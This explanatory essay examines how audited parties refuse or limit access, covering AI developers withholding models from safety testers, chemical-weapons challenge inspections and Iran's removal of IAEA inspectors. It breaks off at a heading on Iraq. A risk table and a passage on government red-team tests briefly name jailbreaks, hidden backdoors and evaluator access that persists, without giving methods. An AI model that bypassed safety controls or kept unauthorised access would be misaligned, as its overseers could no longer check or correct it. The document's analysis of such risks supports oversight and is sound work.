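# The right of inspected organisations to refuse auditors and observers, and the disclosure of access limits in AI audits

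## What can be refused, why, and what a refusal tells an outsider

Inspections, audits and safety tests depend on access, and the organisation under examination usually controls some of it. A state may be able to reject an individual weapons inspector, a company's managers can withhold a document from its financial auditors, and an AI developer can decline to hand over a model for testing. Treaties, company law and the newer AI laws differ on who may refuse access, on what grounds, and whether anyone must record the refusal.

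On 1 September 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to approved partners. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government-backed body that studies AI safety, had tested Anthropic's earlier models before their release, but Anthropic did not submit this one, according to a Financial Times story relayed in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave no public reason, and most people who know of the decision learned of it from the press.

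In this case, Anthropic was the inspected party, meaning the state, company or AI developer whose activities an outsider checks. AISI was an evaluator, an outsider who tests an AI model or examines a developer's safety practices, with or without formal criteria. An auditor checks an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A refusal is any decision by the inspected party to reject a person, deny access to something or end its participation.

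### Three decisions, three audiences

In the Mythos case, Anthropic refused a particular tester. It had no general objection to outside testing, since comparable American organisations did get the model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some inspections also admit an observer, who accompanies the inspectors on behalf of an interested party but does not conduct the inspection. The inspected party may accept the inspectors and still refuse the observer.

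A different decision concerns the material or the place. The inspected party lets the outsider in and then closes a building, a file or part of a computer system. Any limit on what an auditor or evaluator may see, test, ask or copy is an access restriction. For AI models, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, work with three levels:

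- With black-box access the evaluator can put questions to the model and read the answers, and receives only basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and may allow the evaluator to train the model further on data of its own.
- White-box access opens everything, including the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), the training data and the developer's internal findings.

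The level of access affects how much assurance a clean result provides. A black-box tester can try only a limited number of inputs and may misidentify what caused an answer. Financial auditors call it a scope limitation when they cannot obtain the evidence an opinion needs, and their standards specify the consequences.

The last decision is whether the findings can be published. After the outsider has finished the work, the inspected party may hold an approval right, a contractual power to decide whether a report or a passage in it appears. Or it may ask for redaction, the removal of specified information before publication. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review can catch an error or protect a secret, but it also lets the developer object to an embarrassing finding.

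If an inspected organisation turns away an auditor or observer, there is no report, and a reader may notice that it is missing. A restriction on material is harder to spot because a report still appears, and it can look complete unless its author lists what they could not access.

Who sees the record of a refusal matters as much as whether one exists. The record may go to the body that commissioned the inspection, to a regulator, or to the public. When an AI developer hires its own evaluator, the developer is the commissioning body, so a record sent only to that body goes back to the party that refused. A government that receives the record may not publish it either. The American government's testing centre for AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and two former officials told the news agency that the White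 House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

A recorded refusal is one that the rules require someone to write into a report or notify to a named body. The opposite extreme is a silent exit, a withdrawal that nobody is required or allowed to disclose. Silent exits became a practical question in the nonprofit evaluator METR's 2026 assessments of AI developers.

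### Reasons for refusing

AI developers can document security better than any other reason for refusing access. Hurel and her co-authors drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and people from the AI companies, through consultations and three workshops held between October and December 2025. They described seven risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model and rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it.

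| Risk | What happens | Access that the paper rates high |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary obtains a working copy of the model | Reading the model's internals |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the methods to build something similar | Training data |
| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model, for instance with a hidden backdoor | Changing the model's internals |
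| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safety controls | Ordinary querying; changing the internals |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks through error | Reading the internals; training data; evaluation data |
| Credential compromise | An adversary steals an evaluator's login | Computing infrastructure |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period | Changing the internals; connected tools; computing infrastructure |

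The paper adds weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

The evidence behind the table is uneven. Hurel and colleagues call some of the threats hypothetical and the ratings indicative, and say their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Google supported Hurel and colleagues' project financially, but they oppose blanket restrictions on access. They propose safeguards fitted to each risk, such as logins that expire automatically, session logs, staff vetting, and sealed computing environments from which nobody can export the weights. If those safeguards work, a security concern is usually a better reason to narrow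 or guard access than to refuse it entirely, particularly when the evaluator has asked only to query the model.

Protecting trade secrets overlaps with security, since both competitors and hostile states can use stolen methods. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information necessary, that developers protect weights and training data, and that assessors prove they can handle privileged access before they get it. These recommendations are reasonable, but in a voluntary assessment the developer also decides what is necessary, so the same principle can justify giving assessors extensive access or very little.

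Customers' privacy is another ground for refusal. Usage logs can contain what people typed into a product, and those people never agreed to let an auditor read it. A British government paper of September 2025, which Hurel and colleagues cite, lists privacy, commercial sensitivity and security among the reasons evaluators struggle to get information. Another reason it gives is that AI companies often have no established practice for handing information over.

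An inspector's ties to a rival are another ground for refusal. Someone who examines one company and later advises its competitor carries knowledge between them, whatever they have signed. The RUSI paper lists competitors among those likely to steal models and suggests non-compete clauses. Since a different inspector would solve the problem, this ground can justify refusing a particular person but hardly ever the inspection itself.

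Some reasons for refusing are self-serving. The inspected party may know of a fault and not want it found, fear that testing will delay a launch, or prefer an evaluator with a record of gentle reports. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and accused many companies of blocking certain requests and limiting what their models can do in order to stop researchers finding safety problems. Even when a restriction is real, its motive may be unclear. A filter that stops a safety researcher from drawing out dangerous instructions also stops a criminal, and nobody can tell from the filter which of the two the company meant to stop.

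Outsiders generally cannot tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one, because checking the stated reason would often require the access that was refused. In the Mythos case, British officials had to guess at the reason, and at first they suspected a protectionist turn among American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI then released further models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms to keep these models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By 11 October the White House was reversing its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

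So a government may have been behind what looked like a company's own decision, though it remains unclear whether this happened with Mythos 5.1. An American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model, yet at about the same time AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both can be true only if American testers had finished with Astra first. An outsider could reasonably infer only a little from the refusal. Since other organisations did test Mythos 5.1, it is weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding a fault from everybody.

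Evaluators withhold information too. They commonly keep test questions secret because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. They also have reason to withhold attack methods, since publishing them would help attackers. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, left the prompts and methods that had defeated safeguards out of its report on covert tests of four AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

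### When silence counts as bad news

A reader who can't tell why an organisation refused can still ask how often organisations with something to hide refuse, compared with others. Economists have a well-known argument about this. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) both study sellers who know the quality of their goods and can choose whether to reveal it.

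Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each seller can prove its score. If no seller discloses, buyers assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 does better by disclosing. Once those sellers have disclosed, buyers know that a silent seller scores below 50 and assume 25, which gives every seller between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose. The same step repeats down the scale until only the worst seller gains nothing from disclosure. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has the lowest score, even though no law requires disclosure.

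The result holds only if a seller can withhold information but cannot lie about it, disclosure costs nothing, and buyers know that the seller has the information.

Inspections do not fully meet the second condition, because access carries risks for the developer. A developer with a sound model may still refuse in order to protect its weights, so a refusal does not prove that the model has a fault. The third condition fails when outsiders do not know that an inspection was offered. If a company has no published report, readers cannot tell whether it turned an auditor away or was never approached, so it can refuse an inspection to hide a problem without their knowing.

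### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Of 100 companies, 20 have a serious problem. An auditor asks 10 of those 20, and 40 of the other 80, for admission. Six of the 10 with a problem refuse (60%), and 4 of the 40 without one refuse for legitimate reasons (10%). A report is published on every company that admits the auditor.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
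|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor never asked | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Company admitted the auditor | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Company refused | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All companies | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A reader who knows nothing else about a company puts the chance that it has a problem at 20%. If refusals are public, the reader can see which ten companies refused. Six of those ten have a problem, so the reader's estimate for a company that refused rises to 60%. Refusal is six times as common among companies with a problem as among those without, so it multiplies the odds of a problem by six, from 1:4 to 6:4.

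If refusals stay hidden, the reader sees only that a report is missing. Reports are missing for 60 companies, the ten that refused and the 50 that the auditor never approached, and 16 of the 60 have a problem. A company with no report therefore has about a 27% chance of having a problem, not much above the reader's starting estimate of 20%. Secrecy also shifts suspicion from the companies that refused to those that had no chance to agree, because it lowers the reader's estimate for the first group from 60% to 27% and raises it for the second from 20% to 27%.

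An approval right makes it harder for outsiders to tell which companies have a problem. Suppose the four companies that have a problem and let the auditor in use this right to block their reports. Then 64 companies have no report, 20 of them (about 31%) have a problem, and every public report concerns a healthy company.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If legitimate reasons were so common that sound companies also refused 60% of the time, a published refusal would leave the estimate at 20% and give the reader no information. This is a practical reason to make the inspected party give its grounds, and to adopt safeguards like those the RUSI paper proposes, because a refusal is more informative when fewer good reasons for refusing remain. The example also assumes that publication does not change behaviour, but companies that expected it would probably refuse less often, for the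 reason Grossman and Milgrom gave.

The share of companies that the auditor approaches matters just as much. If the auditor asked all 100, then 12 with a problem and 8 without would refuse. The chance that a company with no report had a problem would be 12 in 20, the same 60%, even if no refusals were published. If the auditor asked only one company in ten, that chance would be about 21%. A rule that every company must face inspection can therefore substitute for a rule that refusals must be public. Where inspection is voluntary and patchy, as most testing of AI models has been, the reader needs to know which companies were asked as well as which refused.

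## Chemical weapons inspections: a refused observer is named in the report

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Under its rules for one kind of inspection, if a state asked to send an observer and the inspected state refused, every member government would learn of the request and the refusal.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Most are routine visits to sites that states have declared. A member state that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends inspectors at short notice to any place in the suspected state, declared or not.

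Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse inspectors. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* describes the duty to admit them as unconditional, and contrasts it with the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which included a right of refusal. Observers, however, need the inspected state's consent. Under Article IX, paragraph 12, the state requesting the inspection may send a representative, from its own country or a third member state, only if the inspected state agrees. The inspected state "shall, as a rule, accept the proposed observer", but if it refuses, "that fact shall be recorded in the final report".

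Paragraph 12 does not require the inspected state to give a reason, and it attaches no penalty to a refusal.

### From the request to the report

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contains the detailed timetable. The hours in the table run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, and "perimeter" means the boundary of the site. Time limits are shorter for sites that the state has already declared.

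| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body, may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, sends the inspected state the request and the location |
| By hour 12 | The inspected state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
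| By hour 36 | The inspected state brings the team to the perimeter |
| Within 72 hours of reaching the site | The two sides agree on a perimeter, or the inspected state's proposal becomes final |
| By hour 108 | The inspected state gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| The following 84 hours | The team inspects, for longer if the inspected state agrees |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
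| Within 20 days of the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |
| Within 30 days of the inspection | The team submits the final report |

The request must name the proposed observer, so the Council knows from the start whom the inspected state may later reject. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may vote, and since the threshold is based on all members, excluding them makes the inspection harder to stop.

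An inspected state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive. During that time the inspectors may watch the exits, check departing vehicles and take samples around the perimeter, but they may not search people or private cars as they leave, so the state could remove documents in an employee's car. The state may also propose a larger perimeter, which must contain all of the requested one but gives the inspectors more ground to cover.

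The final report goes to the requesting state, the inspected state, the Council and all other member states. The treaty does not require the OPCW to publish it, and detailed information about the suspected violation stays in an appendix that the OPCW's staff keep under guard. The report must include the facts the team found and its assessment of how much access and cooperation it received.

The inspected state may ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff grant such requests where possible, but the decision is theirs, so the state has no right to approve the report. The state would also struggle to argue that its refusal of an observer is confidential information of this kind, since Article IX expressly requires the report to include it.

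### What the observer may do

An accepted observer may travel to the perimeter, stay in contact with their own embassy throughout, and make recommendations, which the inspectors follow only as far as they see fit. The inspectors must keep the observer informed about the inspection's conduct and findings. But the inspected state decides how much access the observer has inside the site.

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported on a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries talked through an imaginary inspection. They thought an observer from the requesting state made the process more credible, because the observer could confirm that the inspectors had been thorough. The observer can also pass on intelligence that the requesting state left out of its formal request. Refusing the observer therefore removes one way inspectors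 might learn where to look, although the requesting state can still contact the OPCW directly.

A state can accept the observer and then allow them to see almost nothing. In a British mock inspection that Tucker describes, the person playing the observer had orders to collect intelligence, and the hosts confined them to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer called a press conference and accused the hosts of concealing essential information. Paragraph 12 requires a record only when a state refuses the observer, so it would not have applied to these hosts, who had formally accepted theirs. The workshop expected the final report to cover the observer's involvement anyway, so other governments might still have learned of a real case like this.

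National law can determine who refuses an observer. The Attorney General's Chambers' *Observer*, a section of Saint Lucia's law, allows an observer to accompany the inspectors unless a national board notifies the observer in writing that they are excluded. The section lists no grounds for exclusion.

### Covering equipment and closing rooms

Once inside the site, inspectors must negotiate what they can see, a process the treaty calls managed access. The inspected state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but it may take account of property rights and constitutional limits on searches, and may protect national security. In the United States, for example, the government would need a criminal warrant if a private owner refused entry.

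Part X lists measures that the inspected state may take to protect sensitive places and information unrelated to chemical weapons:

- It may remove sensitive papers from offices, log off computers and cover equipment, stores or displays.
- It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the products into which those chemicals break down.
- It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building, instead of entering all of them.
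- In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting them look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its constitution or national security to hide a violation. If the state refuses an observer, however, the Convention requires nothing in return.

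The workshop's imaginary inspection shows how much depends on the substitute. The hosts let the team into five of a research laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random, and all five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the hosts refused to open it because it had not been drawn. If only one room held the evidence, a random draw of five would miss it two times out of three.

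Several participants thought the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then picked five rooms for a closer look. That is nearer to the text of Part X, under which the inspectors choose. Random selection works better for a row of identical storage bunkers, where nothing visible from outside would help an inspector choose.

Restricting chemical analysis can hide as much from inspectors as denying them entry. Tucker describes "blinding" software, which conceals part of a test result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, it shows only whether a sample contains a chemical from the treaty's most tightly controlled list. The chemist cannot see which one or check that the machine is working, and the software does not report a new agent that is on none of the lists. As an alternative, the workshop suggested running the full analysis in front of the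 inspected state's representatives.

It is less clear who prevails if the two sides cannot agree. According to the workshop, a state may use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors accept it, but the U.S. government reads Part X as letting the inspected state deny entry to buildings inside the perimeter. Part X does not name anyone to settle the dispute during the inspection. However, the inspectors can record in their assessment how far the restrictions prevented them from doing their job, much as a financial auditor would report a scope limitation.

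### Why inspectors are harder to refuse than observers

A state may reject individual inspectors too, but it has to do so before it knows an inspection is coming. Under *General Rules of Verification*, Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, the OPCW sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities and qualifications. Each state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject any of them in writing. It can also object to an inspector it accepted earlier, and that objection takes effect 30 days after the OPCW receives it. Once the OPCW notifies a state of an inspection, the state may no longer seek to remove anyone on the team.

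A rejected inspector can still work in other countries. The state that rejects an inspector need not give a reason. It sends its objection to the OPCW's staff, and Part II does not require the staff to tell other governments. If rejections leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the OPCW's work, the Director-General must refer the matter to the Executive Council. Nuclear inspection agreements also let states reject individual inspectors.

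As a further safeguard against partisan inspectors, a challenge inspection team cannot include nationals of the requesting or inspected state. The observer is there to represent the requesting state's interests and will often be one of its nationals.

The U.S. government explains that the ban on late objections to inspectors stops a state from using such objections to delay or hinder an inspection. In its comment on paragraph 12, it restates the observer rule without explaining it. The two rules most likely differ because an inspection can go ahead without an observer but not without inspectors. The Tucker workshop also pointed out that an observer does not have the inspectors' duty to safeguard sensitive data. The workshop took place long after the treaty talks, so its view is only indirect evidence of what the drafters intended.

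The origin of the clause on stopping an inspection is better documented. Some developing countries feared that other countries would abuse challenge inspections, and wanted the Executive Council to decide whether each one should take place. The United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. They compromised on the three-quarters vote with its 12-hour limit. The observer clause may come from a similar bargain, since the inspected state can refuse an observer but other governments learn of the refusal.

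What those governments could infer from a refusal would depend on the rest of the report. Almost any state has secrets it would not want a rival's representative to see, and paragraph 12 does not require it to say which ones it is protecting. If a state refused the observer but opened every building to the inspectors, the most likely explanation would be that it distrusted the requesting state. The refusal would be more worrying if the state had also kept the inspectors out of several buildings.

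Inspectors may question a site's staff in the presence of the state's representatives. If the state blocks an interview or an answer, the team may note the refusal in its report, together with any explanation. By contrast, the refusal of an observer must be recorded, but the treaty does not require reasons.

### The same clause in the nuclear test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a nearly identical clause in Article IV, paragraph 61. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, the inspected state should as a rule accept, and a refusal goes into the inspection report. The inspected state must tell the treaty organisation's Director-General within 12 hours of the inspection's approval whether it accepts the observer. States that request an inspection together may send no more than three observers in total.

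The bigger difference is in how an inspection starts. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must vote for an inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of that treaty's own council vote against it.

No state can use the test-ban clause yet, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states to take effect, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

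### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The chemical weapons clause is in force but also untested. When Tucker published the workshop's proceedings in August 2002, no state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. No state is known to have requested one since.

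The workshop participants gave mainly political explanations. A state that requests an inspection may expose its intelligence sources and invite a retaliatory request. The long disuse of challenge inspections has also made requesting one riskier, because governments now expect the first to expose a clear violation. The participants thought this expectation unrealistic. They believed that a state with filled chemical munitions would almost certainly keep the inspectors out, despite having no right to, because refusal would do it less political damage than being caught.

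Syria is the hardest case to explain. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the OPCW came to doubt that Syria had declared its whole weapons programme. Supporters of a challenge inspection could argue that inspectors would reach undeclared sites at short notice, and that any obstruction would be reported to every member government. Syria's allies would have been very unlikely to find the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection.

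There were also reasons not to request a challenge inspection. Inspectors would have been working in a war zone, and Syria could have emptied a site in the days before access and then cited the clean report as proof of innocence. The OPCW could also investigate without a challenge inspection. One of its teams did so and found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons.

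No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no state has had the chance to refuse an observer. The lack of recorded refusals is therefore not evidence that recording them deters states from refusing, or that other governments would treat a recorded refusal as a warning. The clause does show that governments with military secrets to protect were willing, at least on paper, to make disclosing a refusal compulsory. The practical evidence comes from trial inspections, which Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had all run by 2002. These trials used teams of about ten people, although a large site might need many more, and no participating government faced a real accusation.

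## Nuclear inspections: rejecting individual inspectors, and Iran's use of that right

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends. A state can reject an inspector when the Agency proposes them, or years after accepting them, without giving a reason. In September 2023 Iran used this right to remove some of the inspectors who knew its uranium enrichment plants best. The Agency's head objected in public, so the case is better documented than most refusals.

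### How the Agency designates an inspector

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons let the Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Each state signs its own safeguards agreement, based on a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces online. Iran's agreement follows the model and has been in force since May 1974.

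Paragraph 85 of the model sets out how an official becomes an inspector for a particular state:

- The Director General, who heads the Agency, sends the state the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade in writing.
- The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts.
- The Director General may designate anyone the state has accepted.
- If the state later asks for a designation to end, the Director General must immediately confirm the withdrawal.

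Paragraph 86 adds that the state must grant designated inspectors their visas as quickly as possible.

Under paragraph 9, a state may object to an inspector when the Agency proposes them "or at any other time after a designation has been made", and the Agency must then propose somebody else. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the nuclear designation rules do not bar objections once the state knows an inspection is coming. The Agency names the inspectors when it gives notice of a routine inspection, a day or a week ahead, so on the wording alone, a state could learn who was coming and then object.

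Paragraph 9 sets one limit on the right to refuse inspectors. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the Agency's 35-nation governing body, "with a view to appropriate action". The model agreement does not specify how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate. The IAEA's 1961 inspection rules, which predate the NPT, had the same sequence of objection, alternative and referral.

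Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the model give the Board stronger powers. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to take a step that is "essential and urgent" for verification. Under paragraph 19, it can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. Neither paragraph mentions the rejection of inspectors, but either could apply if rejections hindered verification enough.

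These rules do not require anyone to publish the rejection of an inspector or record it in any report, whereas a chemical weapons inspection report must record the refusal of an observer. Paragraph 5 forbids the Agency to publish information it obtains while carrying out the agreement, though the Agency may give the Board what the Board needs. An ordinary rejection can therefore be known only to the state and the Agency's staff, and outsiders do not know how often states other than Iran reject inspectors.

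### When silence counts as acceptance

The Additional Protocol is a further agreement that gives the Agency wider access to information and places. Under Article 11, the Agency tells the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the designation takes effect if the state does not reject that person within three months. Under the older model, silence does not count as acceptance, so a state can keep inspectors out just by not replying.

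The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), describes states as agreeing to accept designations and issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. This is slightly too strong, because a state can still reject an inspector within the three months. Article 11 also keeps the older provision under which the Director General withdraws a designation at the state's request.

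The difference did not affect Iran in 2023, because Iran had stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. It had signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. Even if Iran had still been applying the protocol, it could have withdrawn its acceptance of inspectors. Article 11 of the protocol makes it harder for a state to block an inspector by doing nothing, but the state can still object deliberately.

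### Iran's withdrawals in September 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the Agency that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors, after recently withdrawing that of another. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, responded the same day in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023). He gave no exact number, but said that Iran had effectively removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country.

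Those inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", according to Grossi, and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same kind of plant can make reactor fuel or, if enrichment continues for long enough, material for a bomb. An experienced inspector is therefore more valuable at an enrichment plant than at, for instance, a waste store.

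Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ministry's spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, said the four had abused the Board for political purposes despite Iran's cooperation. *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gave the same account. The grievance may have been sincere, but it was about the four governments, not about spying or bias by these inspectors.

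Grossi condemned the withdrawals as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but did not call them a breach. He accepted that the agreement formally permitted them, and objected to how Iran had used the right. Paragraph 9 of the model agreement supports both points, because it lets a state object to any inspector but also obliges the state to take the steps needed for inspectors to work effectively. The model agreement does not specify whether the right or the duty prevails. Unless the Board became involved, the Agency's only remedy was to propose other inspectors.

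Three days later, the four governments that Iran had blamed replied in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023) that the withdrawals would undermine the Agency's ability to do its job. In November, Grossi called the loss a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

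### How the Agency recorded it afterwards

The designation rules require no public record of a refusal, but this one became public because Grossi also reported it to the Board and kept it in his quarterly reports. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2024) repeats that the measure was permitted but "directly and seriously" affected verification, particularly at the enrichment plants. The report was marked for official use only, and the Board released it two days after its date. The IAEA does not invoke the clause on repeated refusals in the report's account of the withdrawals.

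On 5 June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. In the same resolution it used the stronger phrase "essential and urgent" about Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote to Grossi that Iran's position on the inspectors had not changed and would not change. By September Grossi thought a reversal unlikely, saying "Unfortunately this ship has sailed" (Reuters, *Return of barred inspectors to Iran unlikely*, 2024).

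Iran made a small concession when Grossi visited Tehran in November 2024. It agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, and Grossi told the Board that he welcomed this (IAEA, 2024). The offer was consistent with paragraph 9, under which a state that rejects one inspector should receive a proposal for another. But Iran did not commit to accepting the four or offer to take back the inspectors it had removed. Western governments complained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2024) that Iran had still not agreed to reverse its decision.

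### The wider loss of access

Inspections continued after the withdrawals. The enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow were still under regular inspection when Grossi visited them in November 2024. War later stopped the inspections, and Iran then refused to let inspectors return to most sites.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Agency stopped its work when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. This was the Agency's own decision, not a refusal by Iran. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. The United States and Israel began attacking again on 28 February 2026.

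The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) reports that the June 2025 attacks left 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities unaffected. During the reporting period, the Agency entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, whose three units account for three of those 13. Bomb damage therefore cannot explain all of the lost access, although Iran also cited the threat of further attacks. The report does not mention the withdrawn designations or the four possible replacements, which mattered less once inspectors had almost no access.

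| | Withdrawn designations | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|
| When | September 2023 and shortly before | Partial from February 2021, almost complete by June 2026 |
| What the Agency lost | About a third of its core group of experienced inspectors | Entry to every declared site except Bushehr |
| Iran's stated reason | Political abuse of the Board by four governments | Military attacks and the threat of more |
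| Legal position | Permitted by the safeguards agreement | The Agency says that Iran may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances |
| The Board's response | Called for a reversal in June 2024 | Sent Iran's wider non-compliance to the Security Council in September 2026 |

In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Board complained about undeclared nuclear material and about information and access that Iran had withheld, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the Agency's report of 13 November. Tabnak's summary of the resolutions does not mention rejected inspectors.

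Two months after the referral, Bushehr was still the only place open to the Agency. Despite repeated notices of planned inspections, Iran had refused entry even to the Tehran Research Reactor, which the June 2025 attacks had not affected. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

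### How much the lost expertise mattered

The Agency's figures make it possible to roughly separate the two losses. On the eve of the June 2025 attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, about 98%. So almost two years after the withdrawals, the smaller team could still account for nearly all of the most sensitive material that Iran had declared. A year after the attacks, the IAEA could not give a current figure for the size of the stockpile and did not know where it was.

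The withdrawals may still have done harm. Weighing declared material is the part of the job that another trained inspector can most easily take over, but someone who has walked through the same enrichment hall for years may notice that the pipework has changed or that an operator's explanation makes no sense. The figures for declared material would not show whether the reduced team had missed something like that. Grossi was well placed to judge the damage, but he had an interest in getting his staff back, and he published no inspection results from before and after the withdrawals that would let an outsider measure the damage.

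### Iraq in 1997: an objection to nationality

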